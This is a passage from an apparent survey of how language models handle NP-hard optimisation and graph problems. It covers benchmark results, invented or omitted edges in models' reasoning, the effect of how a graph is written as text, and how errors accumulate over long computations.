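| Max Cut | 97 / 95 / 94 | 60 / 37 / 16 |
| Travelling salesman | 97 / 93 / 91 | 21 / 16 / 5 |
| Travelling salesman with time windows | 72 / 46 / 19 | 42 / 10 / 1 |
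| Job-shop scheduling | 71 / 48 / 44 | 59 / 12 / 0 |

In job-shop scheduling, each job must pass through several machines in a fixed order, and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. The share of large instances solved optimally, averaged over 16 configurations, rounds to 0%, so even the best configuration can have solved at most 8% of them optimally.

Jiang and colleagues also group the problems by the form their solutions take. Solutions in the "graph" group are tours, paths or trees. Those in the "set" group are selections, such as the smallest set of vertices that neighbours all the others. Colouring and clique problems are in the "integer" group because their solutions assign a number to each vertex. Over all three sizes, GPT-5.1 found the best answer for 94% of set problems, 75% of integer problems and 58% of graph problems. At least 97% of its answers in each group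 were feasible. The researchers suggest that graph problems are harder because the parts of a tour or tree must form one connected structure, while a selection involves more local choices.

The groups also differ in the number of possible answers, with about 3 × 10²³ tours of 25 cities but only about 34 million ways to select some of 25 vertices. However, this number is a poor guide to difficulty. Finding the largest independent set (a set of vertices with no edges between them) and finding the best Max Cut both involve selecting vertices, and NLCO draws the graphs for both from the same maps of neighbouring districts. On large instances, the models found the largest independent set 63% of the time and the best cut 16% of the time.

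Models also did badly on "bottleneck" objectives, which depend only on the worst element of a solution, such as the last job to finish. GPT-5.1 found the best answer for 56% of these problems, compared with 77% of problems whose objective is a sum. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single local mistake does more damage when one element determines the score.

Two of the researchers' own problems are evidence against that explanation. Both involve choosing sites for p facilities. The p-median problem minimises the total distance to customers, while the p-centre problem, the bottleneck version, minimises the longest distance. The researchers generated instances of both in the same way, and the models did better on large p-centre instances than on large p-median ones. Five of the eight bottleneck problems are scheduling problems, and models also struggled with a scheduling problem that minimises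 a sum, solving 20% of its large instances. So the difficulty may lie more in scheduling than in worst-case objectives.

Timing errors were also the most common rule violations. Of all infeasible answers, 31.7% broke a timing rule, for example by putting two jobs on one machine at once. Another 9.2% broke a budget or capacity limit, and in 12.6% of cases the model reached its token limit without solving the instance. These shares mainly reflect weak models, because the five weakest configurations produced about 65% of the roughly 20,000 infeasible answers, while GPT-5.1 produced only 163. The two travelling-salesman problems give clearer evidence about timing, because the average feasibility rate on large instances fell from 91% to 19% when each city also had to be visited within a set period.

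### Longer answers and diminishing returns

Models write more on larger instances. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 17,000 tokens on small instances and 27,700 on large ones, an increase of about 60%. Over a similar range of sizes, the number of possible tours grows from 2,520 for eight cities to 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty, so the models are clearly not trying every possibility. In its chains of thought, DeepSeek-V3.2 calculated many individual distances on a small delivery problem but assigned customers to vans by rough area on a large one, which suggests that models use less exact methods as problems grow.

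To study whether longer answers help, Jiang and colleagues counted how many instances each model had solved within a given number of tokens. As the token budget grows, the share of instances with a feasible answer rises quickly and then levels off, while the share with the best answer rises more slowly and levels off at a much lower value.

Further reasoning might still help, despite the flat curve. The researchers let each model decide when to stop, so the curve flattens when a model stops at a poor tour, whether or not another 20,000 tokens would have improved it. In a separate test, they sampled up to eight answers per instance from four models without reasoning and kept the best one. Both feasibility and solution quality improved, with most of the gain coming from the first few extra attempts.

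### Benchmarks from 2024 and 2025

Earlier benchmarks found much higher error rates. NPHardEval (Fan and colleagues, 2024) was among the first to sort tasks for language models by complexity class, with three problems each from P, the NP-complete problems and the NP-hard problems. Its NP-complete problems were knapsack, travelling salesman and graph colouring. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that NPHardEval has a finite set of instances, which its makers replace from time to time, so its difficulty cannot keep rising as models improve.

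GraphArena, by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphArena*, introduced a more informative way of scoring. It sorts each answer into one of four categories:

- "correct", for a feasible answer that is also the best
- "suboptimal", for a feasible answer that is not the best
- "hallucinatory", for a properly formatted answer that breaks the rules
- "missing", when the response contains no usable answer

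One of its problems is to find the largest group of researchers in a small network who have all worked with one another. The right answer has four members. DeepSeek-V2 found it, and GPT-4o gave a valid but smaller group of three. Llama 3 8B also named four researchers, but two of them had never worked together. Its answer would have been marked correct if the problem had been only to give the size of the group.

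GraphArena has ten tasks, six of which Tang and colleagues class as NP-complete, and 10,000 problems built from real networks. For those six tasks, the small graphs have at most 14 vertices and the large ones at most 30. On these tasks, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the best answer for 47.8% of small graphs and 7.2% of large ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o did so for 47.3% and 6.3%. Unlike the leading models of 2025, both often broke the rules, doing so in more than 40% of their answers on large graphs.

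Errors also grew with graph size on problems that have fast algorithms, as they did in GrAlgoBench. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the longest of all the shortest paths between two vertices, and its share of infeasible answers rose from 16% on graphs with 5 vertices to more than 80% on graphs with 30. On NP-complete tasks, GPT-4o did about as well as greedy algorithms on small graphs but worse on larger ones.

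Yang and colleagues built NPPC, a benchmark that generates new instances of 25 NP-complete problems at any size, so its difficulty has no upper limit. A program checks each answer. The model has to give an actual solution, such as a valid colouring, because it could guess the answer to a yes/no question. The researchers tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on 12 of the problems at ten levels of difficulty, with 90 instances per level. On 3-SAT, most of the models they accessed online solved at least 80% of instances at the easiest level and almost none at the hardest. DeepSeek R1's accuracy declined most slowly but still ended at 15% or less.

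Part of that fall is built into the test, because the researchers chose the sizes by hand and then adjusted the levels so that models would solve more than 90% of instances on level 1 and fewer than 10% on level 10. The comparison between models is more informative. OpenAI's o3-mini did better than o1-mini, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 better than its predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception at level 10, where it still solved more than half of the instances of a problem about combining short strings into one, even though the prompts exceeded 50,000 tokens.

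As the problems became harder, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first wrote more, and then wrote less. One possible reason is that in some of its failed attempts, R1 stopped searching, noted how much time it had already spent, and submitted a guess.

More recent benchmarks vary the wording as well as the size. According to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *GTA*, GraphOmni has six core tasks and two NP-hard ones as additional stress tests. Its 241,726 core questions combine three levels of difficulty, seven ways of writing out a graph and nine styles of prompt. Xu and colleagues' GT Bench, from September 2026, covers 24 graph problems to be solved without code, including finding the largest clique. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 53.5% on the benchmark's easy half and 33.0% on its hard half.

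### What improved between generations

The best models of 2024 solved fewer than 10% of GraphArena's large NP-complete problems, while the best models of 2025 solved more than half of NLCO's large instances. The instance sizes overlap, but the comparison is rough because NLCO includes problems that are relatively easy for models, such as bin packing, and GraphArena includes difficult ones, such as finding the largest subgraph shared by two graphs.

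Comparisons within one benchmark are safer than comparisons across benchmarks. Turning on reasoning mode raised the share of NLCO's large instances that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved optimally from 31.1% to 54.1%. Standard mode had a limit of 8,192 tokens, but the model used only about half of that on average, so the limit probably explains little of the difference. With reasoning, the model did nearly as well on medium instances as it had on small ones without reasoning, and better on large instances than it had on medium ones without reasoning. Reasoning therefore let it solve problems about one size tier larger at a similar rate, which in the travelling-salesman problem means five to eight more cities.

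The differences among reasoning models are smaller. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 53.1% on large instances, and GPT-5.1, released later that year, scored 57.2%. GPT-5.1 also used 29% fewer tokens. It ran at medium reasoning effort while o4-mini ran at high, so the comparison may understate the progress.

The newest model in NLCO, Gemini 3 Flash, is from December 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so NLCO's figures probably understate what models in autumn 2026 can do in text alone.

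### What a falling curve can show

Token limits explain part of the decline in accuracy with problem size in some tests. In NPPC, most of QwQ-32B's 3-SAT errors occurred because it reached a limit of 7,500 tokens before it finished reasoning, so its decline is weak evidence of how well it could have reasoned with a higher limit. Token limits cannot explain most of the decline among the strongest models in NLCO. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, averaged less than a third of its 64,000-token limit on large instances.

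Exact scoring can also exaggerate a decline, because it counts a tour that is 0.1% too long as wrong, and the number of almost-optimal tours grows with the number of cities. It doesn't explain the whole decline, though, because the answers also got further from optimal as problems grew. Gemini 3 Flash's average gap rose from 0.7% on small instances to 2.1% on medium and 9.4% on large ones, and GPT-5.1's rose from 0.6% to 4.7% and 18.7%. (NLCO averages the logarithm of 1 + gap so that a few terrible answers don't dominate, and these percentages are converted back from that average.)

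Exact scoring affects some problems more than others. A colouring uses a whole number of colours, so a feasible colouring with few colours has a good chance of being optimal. On large instances, about 90% of feasible colourings were optimal, compared with about 5% of feasible tours. On small instances, the average exact-optimality rate for tours was 21%, which is surprisingly low because ten cities have just 181,440 possible tours. The same models scored 42% on routing several vans, even though each van needs a short tour of its own, so the low rate for tours may partly come from how NLCO scores them.

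With 50 instances per problem and size, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so most differences between two models on a single problem are too small to distinguish reliably from sampling error. Each overall score in NLCO covers 2,150 instances, which reduces the margin to about 2 points.

It is harder to tell whether newer models only move the curve outwards or also change its shape. NPPC's results can't show which, because its levels are not evenly spaced in size and different spacing would change the curve's shape. NLCO's results can't either, because it has only three tiers, each covering a range of sizes. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tests much larger graphs and reports that Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 31.7% on graphs with 10 vertices to 0.5% on graphs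 with 10,000, but this is one older model without a successor to compare it with.

The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) describes a "complexity cliff", a sharp drop in performance beyond a certain level of complexity, and takes it as a sign that models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning. NLCO's overall scores decline steadily as problems grow, but averaging over 43 problems could hide cliffs at different sizes. Results vary between individual problems. Success at finding the largest clique falls from 90% to 78%, while success at job-shop scheduling falls from 59% to 12% and then to zero.

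Even a sharp drop in accuracy as problems grow would not be enough to identify the cause. A model that reasons correctly but has a small chance of a mistake at every step would also fail more often as the number of steps grew, and so would a model that misread a few edges in a long graph description. Separating these explanations takes experiments that change one thing at a time, such as the way the prompt describes the graph.

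## Misreading the graph

A model can search flawlessly and still answer wrongly if it searches the wrong graph. Its working contains a *faithful representation* of an instance if the vertices, edges and numbers in it exactly match those in the prompt. Searching well is the separate skill of drawing the right conclusion from the graph in the working, even if that graph is wrong.

In the six-vertex example, a single mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. Suppose a model copies all nine edges correctly but writes, halfway through its chain of thought, that vertices 4 and 5 are neighbours. It is then working on the ten-edge graph, which has no three-colouring. If it searches that graph perfectly, it will report that no three-colouring exists, although the graph in the prompt has six.

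### Invented and omitted edges

An *edge hallucination* occurs when a model reasons as if the graph had an edge that the prompt does not list. It does not always lead to a wrong answer. In the six-vertex graph, six pairs of vertices have no edge between them. Joining 4-5, 2-4, 2-5 or 1-3 would make three-colouring impossible, but joining 3-4 or 1-5 would leave the valid colourings unchanged, because those vertices already have different colours in all of them.

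A model can also leave out an edge. Without the edge 3-5, it will find 12 three-colourings instead of six, and half of them give vertices 3 and 5 the same colour.

The two mistakes have opposite effects. An extra edge adds a constraint, so any colouring that is valid for the enlarged graph is also valid for the original. A model that invents edges but otherwise reasons correctly will therefore never produce a clash, but it may use too many colours or give a *false impossibility answer*, reporting that no solution exists when one does. In other problems the effects can be reversed.

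| Problem | Possible result of an invented edge | Possible result of an omitted edge |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | False impossibility answer, or too many colours | Two neighbours with the same colour |
| Largest independent set | A set that is too small | A set containing two neighbours |
| Largest clique | A "clique" with a missing edge | A clique that is too small |
| Path between two vertices | A path with a step that does not exist | A false report that there is no path |

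The type of wrong answer is therefore a clue to its cause, though not proof, because a model that reads the graph correctly and then stops searching too early will also wrongly answer that no solution exists.

### Edge hallucinations in colouring problems

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, investigated this clue in six reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini. They tested o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort and Grok at two, for a total of nine configurations.

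In the easier problem set, the task was to find a two-colouring of each of the 63 graphs with four vertices and at least one edge. In the harder set, it was to find a four-colouring of each of 500 random graphs with eight vertices and 14 to 23 edges, of which 306 were four-colourable. Each problem came in two wordings. The "Math" wording listed the edges as pairs of numbers and asked for a colouring. The "Friends" wording listed friendships among people named Alice, Bob and so on, who were going to a party and did not want to wear the same colour shirt as a friend. Every configuration received every problem five times in each wording.

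On the four-vertex graphs, the models made only 18 errors in 5,670 attempts. In all 18, the model gave adjacent vertices the same colour, which invented edges cannot explain.

On the eight-vertex graphs, every configuration except Grok at high effort, which made only five errors, failed most often by wrongly answering that no colouring exists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on more than 10% of colourable problems in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok made no errors in 2,500 attempts on the Math wording. On the Friends wording, o3-mini made two errors and Grok made five, but Grok's five contained only two distinct responses, repeated word for word.

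To find out how many of the wrong "impossible" answers came from invented edges, Heyman and Zylberberg used scripts to search the models' text for apparent false claims, which they checked by hand. Because some models hide their chains of thought, the researchers had to rely on Gemini's and high-effort o3-mini's explanations of their answers, and they left out o1-mini and the lower settings of o3-mini. They also checked whether each answer would have been right if the invented edges had existed.

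By this test, invented edges could account for 33 of DeepSeek R1's 39 false impossibility answers in the Math wording, and for 15 of Gemini's 16 in the Friends wording. For Grok at low effort, they could account for only 17 of 143 in the Math wording. The scripts may have missed some invented edges, so these counts are approximate lower bounds. Even so, Grok's other 126 errors probably have a different cause, such as a search that stopped too early.

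Many responses contained an invented edge but still ended with the right answer. Sometimes the edge made no difference, and sometimes the model corrected its mistake. Such corrections may partly explain why high-effort settings did so well, although the researchers did not count them.

The invented edges also followed a pattern. The models most often invented the edge 6-7, between the two highest-numbered vertices, followed by 5-6 and 5-7, even though the graphs were randomly generated without favouring any of the eight vertices. In the Friends wording, they most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people in the alphabetical list.

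### Testing whether invented edges cause the errors

A chain of thought does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so an invented edge in the text may not be what caused the error. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore designed problems on which edge hallucinations would be more likely to cause wrong answers, and looked only at the final answers. One set had 400 colourable eight-vertex graphs with 20 to 23 edges, each of which would become uncolourable if a particular edge were added. In a second set, built in the same way, that edge was always the one between vertices 6 and 7.

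For almost every model and wording, the error rate rose from the original colourable problems to the first new set, and again to the second. The second rise is more informative because the two new sets have the same numbers of vertices and edges. The comparison is still imperfect, since requiring that 6-7 be critical favours graphs with many critical missing edges, which may be harder for other reasons. Renumbering the vertices of the same graphs would have been a cleaner test. But the text of the answers provides similar evidence, because for Claude and low-effort Grok, the share of false impossibility answers that invented edges could explain also increased greatly from set to set.

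Another experiment makes search difficulty a less likely explanation. In an earlier study, Heyman and Zylberberg had concluded that reasoning models' main weakness was exploring alternatives, because o1-mini and DeepSeek R1 made more errors on graphs that are hard to colour greedily. Those graphs also tend to have more edges. When they later compared 711 colourable graphs with either 19 or 20 edges, both models tended to make fewer errors on the graphs that were harder to colour greedily. On graphs this small, the need to backtrack does not seem to cause the errors. It may matter more on larger problems, such as the 3-SAT formulas that Zhang, Chen and Chen used.

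The two most accurate configurations, o3-mini and Grok at high effort, also attempted six-colourings of 500 graphs with 12 vertices. Their error rates were at most a few percent, though much higher than on eight vertices, and most errors were again wrong claims that no colouring existed. Invented edges could explain most of these claims, but only 9 of Grok's 24 in the Math wording. The most frequently invented edge was 10-11, so the bias is towards an edge between the two highest-numbered vertices rather than the numbers 6 and 7 specifically.

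Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that the models may confuse the prompt with their own earlier text, or represent high-numbered vertices too similarly, but they tested neither idea. Their example prompts list the edges in sorted order, so the highest-numbered vertices appear near the end of the list. The bias could come from a vertex's position in the list instead of its number.

### Omitted edges in path-finding

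Path-finding allows an independent check, because the two kinds of misreading should swap effects there. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of one-way edges and asked for a path between two vertices. This problem is far from NP-hard, since a simple search solves it in time proportional to the size of the graph.

The researchers read a sample of DeepSeek R1's failed attempts on graphs where it had to look at least 300 steps ahead to choose the right first step. In 20 attempts, the model wrongly reported that there was no path. It overlooked a necessary edge partway along the path in 15 of these, overlooked an edge out of the starting vertex in five, and invented an edge in only two. In another 20 attempts, it gave an incorrect path. It invented an edge in 16 of those and overlooked one partway along the path in 13,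 often doing both in the same attempt.

This matches what the table above predicts, and it complicates one of Heyman and Zylberberg's conclusions. They inferred from the scarcity of invalid colourings that models overlook edges much less often than they invent them, but they did not search for overlooked edges. A colouring can still be valid when the model overlooks an edge, if the edge's two ends happen to receive different colours, so counting invalid colourings underestimates how often models overlook edges. The difference may also come from prompt length, because these path-finding prompts listed far more edges than the colouring prompts did.

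Reasoning models invented edges much less often than ordinary models did in Rameshkumar and colleagues' tests, where the rate exceeded 50% in some conditions. The problem persisted in later models, as Qwen3-32B's errors in GrAlgoBench showed. But these results are all for models from 2024 and 2025, and given the near-perfect scores at high effort, they may not apply to the models of late 2026.

### GraphGym and the cost of putting a graph in the prompt

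A different approach is to change how the graph is supplied to the computation. Wang and colleagues did this in August 2026 with GraphGym, a benchmark of 202 tasks. They started with 40 classical graph problems and 60 exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. A language model then combined up to four of these into a single task and wrote reference solutions, which human annotators tested. Each task can have graphs with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 vertices.

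The researchers tested 16 models, including o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 4, in three modes. In one, the model solves the problem using only text. In the other two, it writes code, with the graph either in the prompt or in a file that the program reads. The table shows the average percentage of completely correct answers across six families of models.

| Vertices | Text only | Code, graph in prompt | Code, graph in file |
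|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| 100 | 38.8 | 52.3 | 74.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 23.1 | 71.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 46.3 |

Putting the graph in the prompt rather than in a file makes almost no difference to the programs when the graph has ten vertices, but the gap grows to 48 points at 1,000 vertices.

Misreading cannot explain most of the failures in the bottom row. Even a sparse graph with 10,000 vertices takes up about 117,000 tokens. At this size, 79% of DeepSeek-V3.2's text-mode attempts failed because the prompt did not fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

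The drop in the file column is misleading for another reason. The scoring appears to count missing graphs as failures. GraphGym has graphs with 10,000 vertices for only 118 of its 202 tasks. Each task has two descriptions, so 168 of the 404 possible attempts have no graph, and most models have between 164 and 168 failed attempts at this size. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to programs that exceeded the 60-second limit. Among the attempts that produced a usable answer, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy with a file fell only from 87.3% with 10 vertices to 86.0% with 10,000.

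The step from 10 to 100 vertices is more informative, because nearly all the prompts still fit. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on usable answers fell from 83.0% to 57.3% in text mode, but only from 87.3% to 86.2% with a file. The model can evidently find a suitable method for most of these tasks. In text mode it must also read the graph correctly and carry out the method by hand, and these scores do not show how much of the drop comes from errors in each.

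When the graph is in the prompt, Wang and colleagues normally supply the correct graph themselves and test only the part of the program that solves the task, so the scores in the table do not penalise copying errors. When they also checked whether the program reproduced the graph exactly, it did so 54.5% of the time on average. The rate was 88.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 53.1% for o4-mini and 14.7% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. Requiring both a correct graph and a correct solution lowered the average score from 39.0% to 24.5%.

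Some of these copying failures have causes other than misreading. Some models ran out of output tokens while writing out a large graph, and others wrote only the solving function and omitted the graph. In each case, the user gets a program without the correct graph. Similar copying errors can also corrupt the input to a classical solver.

Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test, with six models and 12 tasks, in which they adjusted the graphs to fit each model's context window. The average score in text mode was 47.2% for graphs with ten vertices and 29.9% when the prompt filled a tenth of the window. For programs, the score fell from 75.6% to 52.8% when the graph was in the prompt, and from 73.2% to 70.1% when it was only in a file. Long descriptions of graphs therefore cause errors well before they exceed the context window.

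Many of GraphGym's tasks are not NP-hard. Fast algorithms can decide, for example, whether two vertices are connected or whether a graph contains a triangle. The decline in text mode is therefore further evidence that models fail on large graphs for reasons unrelated to NP-hardness. For the same reason, GraphGym's scores are a poor guide to how well models colour graphs or plan routes. The copying results are more relevant to those problems, because a model has to read the edges correctly to answer any question about a graph.

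### How the text describes the graph

Writing a graph as text imposes an order that the graph itself doesn't have. *Colorful Talks with Graphs* (2026) treats the conversion from graph to text as a separate step and points out that the same graph can have many descriptions. Here is the six-vertex graph in the three most common layouts.

| Layout | Six-vertex graph | Entries for n vertices and m edges |
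|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 0-1, 0-2, 0-3, 0-4, 0-5, 1-2, 1-4, 2-3, 3-5 | m |
| Adjacency list | 0: 1 2 3 4 5; 1: 0 2 4; 2: 0 1 3; 3: 0 2 5; 4: 0 1; 5: 0 3 | 2m |
| Adjacency matrix | 011111, 101010, 110100, 101001, 110000, 100100 | n² |

To colour vertex 3, a model must identify its neighbours. In the adjacency list they are all in one place. In the edge list they are spread over three entries, and the model must go through the whole list to rule out a fourth. In the matrix it must count positions along a row of zeros and ones. For a graph with 100 vertices and 200 edges, the matrix has 10,000 entries, compared with 200 in the edge list.

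Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk like a Graph*, were among the first to show that such choices matter. They varied the names of the vertices and how edges were described, for example as friendships. According to *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), they found accuracy differences of 4.8% to 61.8% across nine graph descriptions and five versions of PaLM, a Google model of the time. Because the names and edge descriptions changed together, the experiment could not show which mattered more.

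In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) varied the vertex numbering, the layout and the file format separately. They tested six models on 49 tasks with 100 graphs each. The models were two versions of Qwen, two G1 models (which other researchers had made by training Qwen further on graph problems) and two larger gpt-oss models from OpenAI.

Accuracy often fell substantially when graphs were given as matrices. Shuffling an edge list also lowered accuracy, particularly for G1. Shuffling an adjacency list did less harm because each vertex's neighbours stayed together. G1's extra training had made it better at graph problems but more dependent on the format it had trained on. Across four file formats, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter G1 varied by 10.5 points on average (one standard deviation), compared with 5.9 for the Qwen model of the same size and 3.5 for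 gpt-oss-120B, which scored 88% in three of the four formats.

Layout also had an effect in other comparisons, though not always a large one. In *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026), adjacency lists generally led to smaller errors than edge lists, with some exceptions for Llama-3.2-3B. Reasoning models may compensate for an awkward layout by writing more. In *GraphOmni* (2025), o4-mini used an average of 1,119 reasoning tokens with adjacency lists and 1,536 with matrices.

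The order in which a prompt lists the edges can matter even more than the layout. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested models on graphs made of a single long chain, where the only task is to find the next edge at each step. Accuracy fell quickly as the chains grew, but every model was nearly perfect when the prompt listed the edges in the order the model had to follow them. The graph and the number of steps were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from finding the right edge in the text.

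By contrast, turning the problem into a story seems to matter little on average. GraphGym describes each task once in graph terms and once as a practical situation, such as a transport network, and models averaged 34.8% and 33.0% respectively in text mode. Some models are more sensitive, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was to the Friends wording.

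## Errors that accumulate over a long computation

Even a model that reads every edge correctly must carry out a long series of steps, and a mistake in any one of them can make the answer wrong. The chance of at least one mistake grows quickly with the number of steps, even when the error rate per step is small.

### The simplest model

Suppose that a calculation has m steps, that each step goes wrong with probability e, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The result is right only if every step is right, so

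P(all m steps right) = (1 − e)^m.

If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect run is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. For a small per-step error rate e, the chance falls to 50% after about 0.69/e steps.

| Errors per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 0.004% |
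| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it would let the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same overall success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship between step accuracy and task length to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. The paper states that the calculation assumes each step has the same error rate, whatever happened before it, and that the model does not correct itself.

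To test the first assumption, the researchers designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes without a chain of thought. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect run within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

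Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. They scored each new turn on whether the model added the right number to its previous total. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained errors, and larger models were no less prone to this. However, earlier errors did not make reasoning models less accurate.

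The chance of a perfect run depends only on the error rate while every earlier step is correct, so a rise in errors after the first mistake doesn't affect it. But using an average error rate that includes those later steps in the formula makes perfect runs look rarer than they are. The error rate also rises with length in runs that are still correct, which makes long perfect runs rarer than a constant error rate predicts.

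The second assumption is too pessimistic for reasoning models. In Heyman and Zylberberg's graph-colouring experiments, these models corrected some of the edges they had invented. If a model corrects a share r of its errors, its effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − r). Correcting nine errors in ten therefore makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

### An error rate that rises with depth

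In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) replace the constant error rate with one that grows. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML and revised it substantially in August 2026. The figures below are from the revision.

The eight tasks all involve tracking an exact state through a series of changes. Five use computer-generated problems: rearranging a list, following a simple automaton, doing chained arithmetic, evaluating Boolean circuits, and tracing variables through short Python programs. The other three use problems from existing benchmarks on software bugs, website navigation, and database queries.

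The main task is to rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. For example, three swaps turn 3 1 4 2 5 into 1 3 4 2 5, then 1 3 2 4 5, then 1 2 3 4 5. The model writes out each swap and the resulting list, and a program applies the swaps to check whether they reach the target. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the list one step closer to the target, so a model that follows this rule never has to backtrack. The task therefore doesn't require a search, although Guo and colleagues describe it as one.

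In their model, the error rate at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is the initial error rate and γ/L is the increase with each step. Multiplying the chances of getting each step right, and using the inequality 1 − x ≤ exp(−x), gives

P(all m steps right) ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/2L).

The last term grows with the square of m, so accuracy falls faster than under a constant error rate. The "deterministic horizon" d* is the depth at which this bound reaches 50%. Replacing m(m + 1) with m² and solving the quadratic equation gives

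d* = (−ε₀L + √(ε₀²L² + 2γL ln 2)) / γ.

For GPT-4o, the researchers use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150. The error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, reaching 4% at step 20. The formula gives (−3 + √(9 + 31.19)) / 0.15, or about 22 steps, compared with about 35 at a constant error rate of 2%.

The next table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the list task, in percent. In the last column, the model could call an exact solver.

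| Swaps needed | Text only | Text only, told the number of swaps | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| 11–20 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 93.8 |
| 21–30 | 43.0 | 51.4 | 92.1 |
| 31–40 | 25.8 | 30.4 | 89.4 |
| 41–50 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 86.7 |
| Over 50 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 82.3 |

Guo and colleagues tested 12 models, including o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On problems that need more than 20 swaps, the models scored between 17% and 42% in text and between 76% and 94% with a solver. Their text-only accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. The comparison favours the solver, because it was exact and the model only had to pass it two lists. The errors that remained with the solver came from formatting and copying. The solver improved accuracy at every depth, so the 50% point does not mark where using one becomes worthwhile.

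### How much of the horizon is theory

The decline with depth was measured, and a statistical test on GPT-4o's 5,000 individual results rejects a constant error rate. The formula adds less than it seems to, because Guo and colleagues fitted its parameters to the same results. The figure of 22 steps therefore summarises the curve rather than predicting it. The data determine only the ratio γ/L, and the researchers assumed L = 150. A more flexible curve fits the results better. The formula also describes runs without a single error, but the experiment scored only the end result, so a model that made an error and recovered counted as correct.

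Deeper problems in the list task also have longer lists, which could by itself raise the error rate. The automaton task keeps the number of states fixed as the sequence gets longer, and GPT-4o's horizon there was similar, at 21 steps. On the list task, Llama 3.3 70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o (28 swaps against 22) but is less accurate on problems that need more than 20 swaps (24.6% against 28.3%). Both results can be true only if Llama's accuracy drops very steeply soon after 28 swaps.

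The explanation for the decline changed between versions. The first version attributed the failures to the information capacity of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, and presented a theorem that limits how many states a model can track. In the revision, the bound for GPT-4o is about 18,400 bits, based on outside estimates of the model's size, while a 16-item list needs about 44. The revision therefore concludes that total capacity is not the binding constraint and proposes instead that attention delivers less usable information at each step as the text grows. In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, with correlations of around −0.7, but both change with depth, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

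The first version also claimed to prove that fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) could not overcome the limit. The revision treats this as an empirical pattern and lowers the reported gain from 3.2% to 0.9 percentage points on problems with more than 20 swaps. That result comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, which is weak evidence for a limit on all transformers.

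The number of steps a model can carry out correctly depends on the task as well as the model. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task is a counterexample to the statement in Guo and colleagues' conference slides that attention can no longer track an exact state past about 20 steps. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek R1 carried out over 100 steps in a single reply, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, even a 50% chance of getting 2,100 steps right requires an error rate of about one in 3,000 per step. R1 reached only 29 swaps in the list task, but a running total is much easier to keep track of than a list of 16 items, so its two results are compatible.

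### Four puzzles and a collapse

In June 2025, a group at Apple started a public argument about long computations. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
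- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
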